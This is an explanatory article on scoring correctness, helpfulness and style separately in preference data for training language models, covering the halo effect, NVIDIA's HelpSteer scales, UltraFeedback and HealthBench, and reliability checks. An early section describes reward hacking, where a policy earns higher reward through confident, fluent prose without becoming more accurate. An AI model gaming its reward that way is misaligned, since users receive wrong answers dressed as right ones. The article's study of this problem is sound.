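# Rating correctness, helpfulness and style separately in preference data

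## What problem are separate ratings meant to solve?

Preference data are judgments of language models' answers to users' requests. Developers collect them to train models to give answers that people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters usually give each answer a single overall verdict, which mixes whether the answer is right with how well it reads, so a model can earn better verdicts by improving either. To separate these qualities, some developers and researchers ask for several verdicts on the same answer: one on correctness (whether what it says is true), one on helpfulness (whether it does what the user needed) and one on style (its tone, confidence, clarity, length and formatting). Each quality scored separately is called a dimension.

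### From a rating to a trained model

Collecting preference data starts with a set of requests and some answers to them, usually written by models. Raters either score each answer on a scale, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers to the same request. Either method can produce an overall score, meaning a rating or choice that covers all qualities at once. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes the single overall score as the standard way for people to evaluate open-ended text from language models.

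People cannot judge answers as fast as a training run produces them, so the developer uses their judgments to train a reward model that scores answers in their place. The model takes a request and an answer and returns a number. Training brings that number close to the raters' score or, if the data are choices between answers, makes the number for the chosen answer higher than the number for the rejected one.

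The policy, the language model the developer wants to improve, then writes answers to new requests. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times, and no one reads most of the answers. Whatever the raters favoured, knowingly or not, now shapes the policy. If they favoured confident prose, more confident prose will raise the reward even if the answers are no more accurate. Engineers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Ratings shape the policy in the same way if the developer replaces the human raters with a language model, called a model judge.

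### What an overall preference leaves out

Suppose a user asks why winter is colder than summer. A plain but correct answer reads, "The Earth is tilted. In winter your half leans away from the Sun, so the sunlight is weaker and the days are shorter." Another answer is three well-written paragraphs on the Earth's elliptical orbit, which confidently claim that winter comes when the planet is farthest from the Sun. That is wrong, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter.

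Suppose a rater prefers a fluent answer that contains a mistake to a plain, correct one. She may have believed the mistake, or she may have noticed it and still thought the fluent answer was the better explanation. The dataset records the same preference in both cases, and training shifts the reward model equally towards the fluent answer and whatever distinguishes it from the plain one. A single overall rating scale does not help much, because she could give the fluent answer a 4 and the plain one a 3 for either reason.

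A developer would want to know which it was. Raters who miss errors need more time, better sources or more expertise. Raters who see errors and forgive them have different priorities from the developer, and more fact-checking will not change those. Separate scores can tell these raters apart, as some invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 5 show:

| | Plain right answer | Fluent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
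| Rater who saw the error | correctness 5, style 2 | correctness 1, style 5 |
| Rater who missed the error | correctness 3, style 2 | correctness 5, style 5 |

The top row shows a trade-off that an overall preference would have hidden. The bottom row still contains the rater's mistake, now in the "correctness" column.

There is some evidence that factual errors count for little in overall scores. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error, including false statements, refusals to answer and misuse of information from the request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misused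 information lowered it by much less. Six of the ten kinds of error had some effect. The other four were so rare (under 1% of texts) that finding no effect for them means little.

So the overall score reflects a range of faults, and it is cheap to collect. Hosking and colleagues call its coverage fairly good, but they object that errors that take effort to find affect it too little. They suspect that raters take shortcuts and rely on what is immediately visible, such as fluency. The regression cannot confirm this, because the people who gave the overall scores did not mark errors, and so we can't tell whether they overlooked the false statements or minded them less. The error marks also came from crowdworkers, and if they missed some errors, the regression would underestimate how much an error lowers the score.

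### The halo effect

The rater who missed the error may not have known why winters are cold, or the prose may have swayed her judgment. Psychologists call this kind of influence the halo effect and have studied it for more than a century.

The name goes back to Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. In a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations, estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated, and about equally so, although one would expect some of these traits to go together more than others. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Thorndike then looked at ratings by officers who had been told to judge four qualities independently, and found correlations of .51, .58 and .64. For flying skill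 the average correlation was .67, where he had expected about .25 at most. He attributed this to raters thinking of a person as rather good or rather inferior and letting that feeling colour every particular judgment. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, credit Wells and Webb with earlier mentions of the phenomenon.

Thorndike's argument depends on his guess about how strongly the qualities should correlate. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, thought that correlations could not establish that the effect exists, because people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. They defined the halo effect as the influence of an overall evaluation of a person on evaluations of that person's individual attributes, and tried to produce it experimentally.

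They filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful of students in one, cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students saw one of the two versions, said how much they would like him as a teacher, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. His mannerisms fared the same way. Students who saw the warm version split about evenly on the accent, while a large majority of the others disliked it. To check that he had not simply smiled more in one of the films, Nisbett and Wilson showed both to another 34 students with the sound off, and ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed. (A silent film cannot rule out a change in the accent.)

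Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill in what they do not know. A rater who doesn't know why winters are cold might reasonably guess that a careful writer has the facts right, and a reference would remove her need to guess. In the strong form, the impression changes a judgment for which the person already has enough evidence, as it did with the instructor's face, so giving the rater a reference may not be enough.

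They also describe an experiment closer to rating text, by Landy and Sigall (1974). Male students gave an essay a higher mark when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, even though they could have judged it from the text alone. The gap was widest when the essay was poor.

The raters' own accounts were unreliable. When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said that it had not. They asked others the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version thought that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less, when the influence ran the other way. One student insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". So if a developer asks raters whether good writing swayed them, a "no" is weak evidence that it didn't.

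Research on language models has extended the idea from people to texts. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that people are more likely to believe information that is easy to process, and that raters who mistake fluency for truthfulness show a halo effect. Their position paper draws more on psychology than on new tests with raters. Hosking and colleagues offer more direct evidence. As an attention check, they included answers that a model had written for a different request. Being off topic did not make the statements in these answers any less true, and the researchers had told raters to judge factuality in absolute terms. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the specific judgments, though some raters may have judged only whether the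 answer was true of the request in front of them.

Model judges may have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including the halo effect, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

### When qualities really do go together

Correctness and style scores can still be correlated when raters judge both accurately. A capable model may well write more clearly than a weak one and also make fewer mistakes, in which case the two scores would rise together across a mixed set of answers.

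Ratings of different qualities can correlate for two reasons, and Cooper's 1981 review of halo research is usually cited for the distinction. *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching* (Michela, 2022) calls the correlation "illusory halo" if it comes from the rater and "true halo" if the qualities really occur together in the things rated. "True correlation" is a less confusing name for the second, since nobody has made an error. Michela's best example of illusory halo comes from Serra and McNeely (2020), who asked students how likely it was that their instructor owned a pet tiger or had tears with magical healing powers. The answers to these and similar questions correlated at .23 with the overall rating of the instructor, and it is hard to imagine that the instructors' real qualities explain this.

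With ordinary qualities, the two sources of correlation are much harder to separate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges that score essays, attributes most of the raw correlation between scores to true correlation. But in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, an experiment with videotaped performances, large differences in the true correlation only slightly changed the correlation between people's ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because they still confounded true and illusory halo. A high correlation between correctness and style scores therefore doesn't prove that style influenced the correctness scores.

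### Two hopes, one resting on the other

People who split the ratings hope that raters asked separately about correctness will judge it on the evidence for correctness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies this reasoning to model judges. In its main runs, each judge scores one criterion at a time, following earlier advice to score criteria separately to avoid halo effects. Cooper's review also gives some support. Michela reports that Cooper expected the least halo where a category is specific and concrete, and "is this statement true?" is more concrete than "how good is this answer?".

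However, Thorndike's officers gave highly correlated ratings for four qualities despite clear instructions to keep them apart. Correctness also takes work to judge, however the rating form is designed. Hosking and colleagues found that agreement between raters was .94 for refusals, which anyone can spot, and .64 for factual errors (1 would be perfect agreement). A correctness rating may reflect only how true the answer felt. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine of the 19 papers they examined from leading medical journals used such impressionistic rating scales to measure factual correctness and completeness.

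Separate ratings are also meant to let the developer decide how much style counts, rather than inherit the raters' balance. With separate scores, this looks like simple arithmetic. If *C* is an answer's correctness score and *S* is its style score, the reward can be *aC* + *bS*, where the developer picks the weights *a* and *b*. For the rater who saw the error about winter, the plain answer's reward is 5*a* + 2*b* and the fluent answer's is *a* + 5*b*. The plain answer therefore gets the higher reward whenever 4*a* is greater than 3*b*, as it is when the weights are equal.

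The rater who missed the error gives the plain answer a total of 3*a* + 2*b* and the fluent one 5*a* + 5*b*. The fluent answer has the higher score on both ratings, so no choice of positive weights can make the plain answer win.

Most cases presumably fall between these two. Suppose that raters perceive correctness fairly well but let style add a little to it, so that the recorded score is *C* + *hS*, where *h* is the strength of the halo. The reward is then *aC* + (*ah* + *b*)*S*. If a developer sets *b* to zero to exclude style, style still has a weight of *ah*. If *h* is 0.25, a point of style adds a quarter as much to the reward as a point of correctness. A negative *b* could cancel this, but only if the developer knew *h*. The correlation between the recorded correctness and style scores does not reveal *h*, because it also reflects any real correlation between correctness and style.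 Real halos need not follow this formula, but developers can still choose how much style counts only to the extent that raters have kept style out of the correctness score.

Even if raters judge correctness perfectly, the developer could still lose control of style later. If well-written answers in the data really are correct more often, a reward model may learn to predict correctness from the quality of the writing.

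## Which qualities do existing annotation schemes score separately?

There is no standard set of dimensions. Developers who split the ratings each choose their own, and the same word can mean different things in different schemes. Most schemes score truthfulness, although that rating often covers other qualities too. Style is rarely scored on its own, and its parts are spread across several other dimensions.

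### The main schemes

The best-documented lists of qualities come from NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected that public preference datasets did not specify why one answer was more helpful than another, so models trained on them could learn to write longer answers rather than better ones. Their raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how advanced the language is) and verbosity (how wordy the answer is). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same scales on new requests and answers, with at least three raters for each answer instead of one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added programming, science and languages other than English. Its raters scored the same five qualities, now from 1 to 5, and then chose between two answers.

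*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to score 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate task, GPT-4 critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same four dimensions. A model judge scores them one at a time, each against its own rubric (a description of what each score requires).

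MultiPref, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, collects comparisons instead of ratings. For each pair of answers, four people choose which is more helpful, which is more truthful, which is less harmful and which is better overall.

Anthropic and Meta separated safety from helpfulness. For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, crowdworkers talked with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations, but the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Meta also collected helpfulness and safety choices separately for its 2023 model Llama 2, and safety raters marked whether each answer was safe. Both schemes still combine correctness and presentation in the helpfulness choice, so they don't solve the problem of fluent but wrong answers.

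HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests finished models rather than supplying preference data, but it divides quality differently. Physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, and a model judges whether an answer meets them. Each criterion belongs to one of five "axes".

| Scheme | Who rates | Separate dimensions | Scale | Number of ratings | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
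| HelpSteer | people | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 | 1 per answer | helpfulness serves as one |
| HelpSteer2 | people | the same five, and safety | 0 to 4; safety pass or fail | at least 3 per answer | helpfulness, and a choice that NVIDIA published later |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | people | the same five | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 per pair | helpfulness, and a choice |
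| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1 to 5 | 1 per answer and dimension | 1 to 10, in a separate task |
| MultiPref | people | helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | choice | 4 per pair | a choice |
| Anthropic's dataset | people | helpfulness, harmlessness (in different conversations) | choice | 1 per pair | none across the two |
| Llama 2 | people | helpfulness, safety (in different batches) | choice | 1 per pair | none across the two |
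| HealthBench | a model judge, using physicians' criteria | accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness, instruction following | met or not met | 1 per criterion | total of the points earned |

### What counts as correct

NVIDIA asks raters scoring correctness to check that the answer has its facts right and covers everything in the request. HelpSteer2 calls this scale "Correctness/Completeness". In an example Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer raters, a user wants a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light, and the answer only repeats the paragraph's opening sentence, which describes blue light as a natural part of light, including sunlight. That sentence is true, but the answer gets only 1 out of 4 for correctness, presumably because it leaves almost everything out. It gets full marks for coherence.

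The score descriptions mix truth and coverage too. An answer with no false statements and a small omission earns a 3. A rater who follows the wording strictly must give a 2 to a complete answer with one small error, because a 3 rules out misleading information. A 1 is for answers that are "mostly wrong or incomplete", so a developer can't tell from the score alone which problem an answer has.

So polish can raise a correctness score without any halo effect. The plain answer about winter is only two sentences long, and a rater might fairly take off a point for what it leaves out. Longer answers often cover more, so by this definition they can deserve a higher correctness score even if their statements are no more accurate.

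Cui and colleagues divide these qualities differently. When they explain how they chose requests for UltraFeedback, they describe a truthful model as one whose output fits the request and real-world knowledge and does not contradict itself, whereas NVIDIA treats self-contradiction as a fault of coherence. This description does not mention omissions. They describe a helpful model as one that gives useful and correct answers, so both descriptions include correctness. If GPT-4 rated answers by the same definitions, a false statement would lower an answer's score on two scales and count twice in the average of the four scores, which Cui and colleagues used to train a reward model.

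HealthBench has separate axes for accuracy and completeness, so a physician can write one criterion for a fact the answer must get right and another for a warning it must include. But a single criterion can still test both qualities, depending on its wording. If a criterion for the winter question read "names the Earth's tilt as the cause", an inaccurate answer that blames the Earth's orbit would fail it, and so would an incomplete answer that gives no cause.

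### Where style ends up

HelpSteer's coherence, complexity and verbosity scales all relate to presentation. Coherence covers whether an answer is clear, consistent in style and free of repetition. It also covers self-contradiction, which is partly a fault of content because contradictory statements cannot both be true.

Wang and colleagues use "complexity" in two senses in the same paper. They introduce it as intellectual depth, meaning how much expertise it would take to write the answer, but their guidelines ask raters about vocabulary and sentence structure. An answer can use difficult words and still say very little. They think complexity matters because people tend to trust experts more, which is also a good reason to worry that expert-sounding language will raise the correctness score. In HelpSteer3, the complexity scale instead measures how much education a reader needs to understand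 the answer.

Raters give the top verbosity score to an answer that is long for its request, whether the length comes from repetition or "rich and insightful detail", so a high score is not a judgment of quality. None of the five scales separately measures tone, formatting or confidence. If an answer states a falsehood with complete assurance, raters cannot score the assurance separately.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA moved some of the boundaries:

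- Irrelevant information had counted against correctness in HelpSteer2, and now counts against coherence.
- Formatting problems now come under coherence, unless the user asked for a particular format. An answer that gives a bulleted list when the user wanted a table loses points for correctness.
- Too much irrelevant detail lowers coherence, and an answer so short that it omits something important loses points for correctness.
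- The checkbox for failing to correct a false assumption in the request moved from correctness to coherence. However, the rules for choosing between two answers still list this fault under correctness.

Most of these decisions are sensible individually. For example, a list doesn't satisfy a user who asked for a table. But as a result, some presentation faults lower the correctness score by design, and some content faults lower the coherence score. An answer unrelated to the request gets the lowest score on both.

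Helpfulness is broader still. HelpSteer2 calls it the "overall quality rating", and the HelpSteer3 guidelines define it as a rating that takes all the other scales into account. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?". The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3. Both get 4 for correctness and coherence, so the second answer seems to have lost a point for its extra words. NVIDIA's data therefore contain no helpfulness score that excludes style. Helpfulness also overlaps heavily with correctness in practice, and the two scores correlate at .94 in HelpSteer2.

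UltraFeedback has no style scale either, but its other scales cover some aspects of style. The instruction-following scale includes any restrictions the user placed on style or format. The honesty scale comes closest to measuring confidence, because Cui and colleagues want a model to express uncertainty that reflects the limits of its knowledge. Raters still have to judge tone and content together, because deciding whether an answer is too confident requires some idea of how likely it is to be right.

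Cui and colleagues give an example in which a preference for detail affects the instruction-following score. A user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. A two-sentence answer recommends the morning or afternoon and gets a 3, partly because it "lacks detail". A two-paragraph answer gets a 4, with the comment that it could say more about the factors involved. Two longer answers get a 5. The user had not asked for detail, so a different rater might have decided that the short answer followed the instruction best.

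HealthBench comes closest to scoring style separately. Its communication-quality axis covers whether an answer's length, clarity, vocabulary and structure suit the user, so a criterion about plain language falls on a different axis from one about the right dose. Its context-awareness axis, which includes asking for missing information, has no real counterpart on NVIDIA's form.

### From scales back to choices

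After scoring two answers on the five scales, the HelpSteer2 raters also picked the better one. They marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* some months after the ratings. NVIDIA had held them back because it lacked the resources to show their value.

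NVIDIA kept the scales because it wanted to compare reward models that learn from scores with reward models that learn from choices, using the same requests and answers for both. Turning the existing scores into choices had given poor results in early experiments. Wang and colleagues suspected that a five-point scale was too coarse, since two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is better. Their data support this. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

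Choosing between two answers combines correctness and presentation in one judgment, but here NVIDIA told raters how to weigh them. Instruction following came first, then correctness, formatting and finally clarity. If two answers were otherwise tied, raters were to prefer the shorter one. This order is less clear in the rules for rating the strength of a preference. Raters were to mark an answer as "much better" if it was correct and the other was not, but also if the two differed greatly in readability and formatting, so the same label can reflect either a factual error or a poor layout.

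The HelpSteer3-Preference form moved helpfulness to the end of the five scales, with a written explanation of the score. Annotators were supposed to base the strength of their preference between two responses on the gap between the helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues present more than 40,000 of these preferences as the paper's main contribution and include the instructions for the scales only as context. The earlier comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference may explain the change of emphasis. Its best reward model learned first from helpfulness scores and then from preferences, and the researchers judged models trained on preferences most suitable for training a policy. They recommended models trained on scores for filtering data, where a score with a fixed meaning is more useful.

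The justifications contain some information that the choices alone do not. In HelpSteer3-Preference, about half contain a word that the researchers associate with correctness (62% for science questions), about half contain one associated with coherence, and 31% mention length or detail. Counting keywords is a crude method, as the correctness list includes "information" and "understand", and the reasons raters gave may not be the ones that determined their choices.

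### The case for one overall score

An overall score takes less work to collect than separate scores. With four answers to a request, as in HelpSteer, a rater gives 20 scores on five scales but only four on one. The saving may be smaller than these counts suggest, because reading each answer and checking its facts takes most of the effort. A rater who skips the checking to save time will give worse scores however many scales there are. Wang and colleagues argued that rating answers singly takes less work than comparing them, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, but a single overall rating has the same advantage over comparisons.

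A developer with only one score also doesn't need to decide how much each quality counts. The HelpSteer2 researchers searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five scales and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-scale model scored 92.4. The paper adds that using one scale avoids the risk of conflicting training objectives.

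The difference is small, and it is better evidence for training on the helpfulness score alone than for collecting only that score. The helpfulness scores in this comparison came from raters who also had to judge correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Judging those qualities may have made them rate helpfulness more carefully, so a form that asked only about helpfulness might not have produced equally good scores.

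UltraFeedback gave the opposite result. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four separate scores and another on the overall score, adding the same other datasets to both. They tested how often each model matched people's choices in four other datasets. The model trained on separate scores matched them 71.0% of the time on average, and the other 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one dataset, OpenAI's WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. But GPT-4 rated four answers side by side for the separate scores and one at a time for the overall score. Cui and colleagues mention this difference as a possible explanation.

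Overall agreement with people's choices is also a limited test of separate scoring. If people sometimes choose a well-written but incorrect response, a reward model that also scores such responses highly will do well on the test.

Specific scales can miss some qualities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their four specific scales are not exhaustive, and found that together they accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Some of the remaining 27% is surely noise, since only one person rated each answer, but some may be humour, tact or originality. An overall score can reflect these qualities. In HelpSteer3, NVIDIA therefore asks raters to include in the overall rating any relevant quality that the other scales miss.

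### Many yes-or-no questions

Broad scales are hard to use consistently, because one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem is worse for narrow qualities, since "concise" and "very concise" are hard to tell apart. They prefer questions with only two answers. NVIDIA's forms already included some as checkboxes, such as "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing", which separate the two parts of the correctness scale. NVIDIA collected these labels for HelpSteer3-Preference but did not release them with the dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later obtained some of them to test whether reward models can judge a single named quality, because existing tests mostly measured correctness.

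Wang and colleagues derived yes-or-no training labels from feedback that people had already written about 40,821 pairs of answers. A language model turned each piece of feedback into short principles and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. For example, it might turn a complaint that some code needed more explanation into "includes inline comments: no". The model also had to cite the passage it relied on. The researchers discarded principles that an answer only partly satisfied (13.8%), and kept a principle only if every other rater of that answer had raised something similar. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained.

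This scheme labels style and accuracy in the same way, so an answer can be marked "accuracy: yes" and "clarity: no". Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common themes among its 1,414 different principles, and readability also appears. Users of the reward model can specify which principle it applies. The researchers removed "helpfulness" from the list because it described overall quality.

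However, the labels depend on what the raters noticed. If none of them notices that the orbit explanation of winter is wrong, their feedback won't produce the label "accuracy: no". If one rater spots the mistake and the others write only about the prose, the agreement filter discards the correction. Many of the principles are also hardly narrower than the old scales. More than half are a single word, and "accuracy" is still one verdict on everything the answer says.

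HealthBench's criteria are more specific because physicians wrote each one for a particular conversation before any judging began. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something an answer should not do. With criteria this specific, whoever writes them does much of the expert work that the judge would otherwise do. For example, a judge who has never thought about the seasons can still check whether an answer names the Earth's tilt as the cause. Style affects the score only where a physician wrote a criterion for it, and those points can be left out of the total. Specific criteria can miss a false statement that no one anticipated.

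Writing such lists by hand for every request is expensive, so some developers have models write them. Wang and colleagues describe two 2025 systems, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, that generate criteria and then grade answers against them. They object that users cannot substitute their own criteria. A third system, RewardAnything, uses 200 criteria its developers selected by hand. These cover tone and style as well as content, structure and logic, but several language models score answers on them from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. A model can generate the right criteria only if it can identify what a good answer contains. If it attributes winter to the Earth's orbit, it may write a checklist that the fluent wrong answer passes in full.

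## How can a halo be told apart from a real link between qualities?

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, while the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. NVIDIA's raters may have learned to reward accuracy and disregard length, but NVIDIA also changed the requests, the answers and the number of raters, and any of these changes can shift a correlation even if people judge exactly as before.

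### Reading the HelpSteer figures

Wang and colleagues think coherence correlates less with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer (0.50, down from 0.63) because the answers are better. Stronger models wrote most of them, and average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. When almost every answer is coherent, coherence does little to separate the helpful ones from the rest, and factual accuracy matters more. Wang and colleagues take the lower correlation for verbosity to mean that length influenced the raters less, which would make the scores more useful for training a reward model.

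A real link between correctness and helpfulness is plausible, but a halo effect could produce the same high correlation. Thorndike described a halo that comes from a rater's general impression. Drawing on earlier work, Eckes and Jin (2022) add two other causes in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*: a single striking feature that affects every score, and a failure to distinguish between the criteria.

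NVIDIA's definitions overlap, so raters can easily fail in that last way. The overlap also links the scores even when a rater is perfectly careful, since an answer that does half the task loses points on both scales.

The correlation could also be stronger in HelpSteer2 for more ordinary reasons. Helpfulness and correctness scores were both more spread out than in HelpSteer, and large differences between answers are easier to rate consistently than small ones. HelpSteer2 also averaged the scores of several raters, which was not possible in HelpSteer, and averaging cancels some of the random error that weakens a correlation.

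The correlation for verbosity may have fallen mainly because the answers got longer, from an average of 497 characters in one set to 1,493 in the other. An extra sentence often adds something the user needs when answers are very short, but it may be padding when they are long. The correlation could therefore fall even if raters applied the same standard to both sets.

More recent data have the same ambiguity. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated the answers they had chosen on several qualities and perceived longer answers as more factual and informative (a coefficient of 0.09). A measure of information density was almost unrelated to perceived factuality (0.01). The longer answers may have contained more facts, or their length may have made them look well researched.

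### A rough check for shared errors

Random rating errors weaken correlations. If raters partly guessed, even two scores for the same quality would not correlate perfectly. As long as errors on one scale are unrelated to errors on the other, the reliability of the scores (the share of their variation that does not come from rating errors) limits how strongly they can correlate. A correlation above that limit suggests that the scales share some errors.

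NVIDIA's figures allow a back-of-the-envelope version of this check. After filtering, agreement between raters was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose that this is the reliability of one person's score. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average as

*Kρ* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the reliability of one person's score and *K* is the number of people. For three raters it comes to about 0.92. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability of the two scales (strictly, by the square root of the product of their reliabilities) should give the correlation that error-free scores would have. But 0.943 divided by 0.92 is 1.025, and no correlation can exceed 1.

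The most likely reason is that the errors were not independent. The same person filled in both scales, so if she misjudged an answer, she probably misjudged it on both.

Data from the education company Pearson suggest that the check can detect this. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) had some raters score only one quality of school essays while others scored four. Applying the same correction to their figures for the development and organisation of ideas gives 0.84 when different people scored the two qualities and 1.17 when the same people scored both.

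The calculation for HelpSteer2 depends on some assumptions:

- NVIDIA computed the correlation on averages of three ratings. If it used individual ratings, the divisor is 0.79 and the result is even further above 1.
- The agreement figure is a fair estimate of reliability. It would have to be about 0.85, instead of 0.79, to bring the result down to 1.
- Filtering did not distort the figures much. NVIDIA used up to five raters per answer but kept only the three who agreed most. It also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were too far apart. Selecting for agreement makes raters look more reliable than they are, so the true ceiling is probably lower than 0.92.

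Even if the assumptions hold, the shared errors can't account for much of the correlation. Errors make up about 8% of the variation in the averaged scores, so they could add at most 0.08 to the correlation. If they added that much, the parts of the two scores that raters agreed on would still correlate at about 0.94.

The check also doesn't show why the errors were shared, because a halo effect would look the same in the figures as other causes. For example, a strict rater marks everything down, which links the two scales even if neither quality influences the rating of the other. A rater who overlooks an omission will be too generous on both scales because both count omissions.

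The check also misses any halo that all the raters share. If a fluent but wrong answer impresses three people equally, they will agree about it, and the formula treats whatever they agree on as real. Eckes and Jin report that other researchers call this a "common rater halo effect". *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but their ratings still showed halo effects.

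Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a similar problem with a model judge. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers with known right verdicts on ten checklist points and had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, judge them. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong 4.7% of the time, yet its verdicts scored 0.522 on a standard measure of internal consistency, compared with 0.523 for the right verdicts. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the same rates, the measure averaged only 0.470. The judge's errors tended to cluster within the same answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent than they would have with random errors.

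Zhu also simulated a judge with that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A difference in reliability between two datasets may therefore reflect the answers more than the raters.

### Crossing right and wrong with plain and polished

An experimenter can separate correctness from polish by writing answers that combine them in every way. The winter question needs four answers: the correct explanation in plain words, the same explanation in polished prose, and plain and polished versions of the mistaken explanation about the Earth's orbit. Across many questions, half of the polished answers are then correct, and so are half of the plain ones. Because polish and correctness are uncorrelated in this set, if raters still give polished answers higher correctness scores, the polish must be responsible.

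Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they changed the instructor's manner but not his face. Malberg and colleagues adapted it for language models. They asked a model to rate one attribute of something and then described an unrelated attribute favourably or unfavourably to see whether the rating changed.

Here are some invented average correctness ratings from such an experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5:

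| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.2 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| Wrong | 1.4 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| Effect of truth | +1.8 | +1.5 | |

On average, polished writing adds 0.45 points to an answer's score and correctness adds 1.65. These raters respond mostly to the facts, but polish has a little more than a quarter of the effect of correctness. A well-written wrong answer still scores well below a plainly written correct one.

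These averages can hide large differences between raters. Polish might raise the average correctness score of wrong answers by 0.6 points because every rater becomes slightly more generous, or because one rater in five is fooled and gives three points more. The second case is worse for a developer who has only one rater per answer, since some wrong answers will enter the data with high correctness scores.

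In the table, polish helps wrong answers more than right ones. That might happen in reality if raters who recognise a correct answer have less need to rely on the writing, but establishing it takes a large experiment. Suppose 50 people rate each of the four versions and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The standard error for the average effect of polish is then 0.14, so 0.45 is clearly above zero. The standard error for the difference between the two effects of polish is 0.28, almost as large as the difference itself.

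The results can also help to interpret ordinary data. Suppose that 80% of the polished answers in a dataset are right, but only 50% of the plain ones. With the ratings in the table, the polished answers would average 3.2 for correctness and the plain ones 2.3. The dataset alone would show only the total gap of 0.9 points, of which about 0.5 exists because the polished answers are right more often and about 0.4 is halo.

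The difficult part is changing the wording without changing the content. Polishing a sentence often removes a "probably", which turns a cautious claim into a stronger one that may be false. A longer version may also add a useful example, which could deserve an extra point under NVIDIA's definition of correctness. The experimenter can list the claims in both versions, check that they match, and ask raters only whether the claims are true. A separate group can rate the style to confirm that the polished versions read better.

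Each rater should also see only one version of an answer. A rater who sees both the tilt explanation and the orbit explanation will notice that they conflict and may look up which is right. But raters in ordinary annotation do sometimes see conflicting answers, so an experimenter who wants to know how a particular form performs may prefer to show the versions in pairs.

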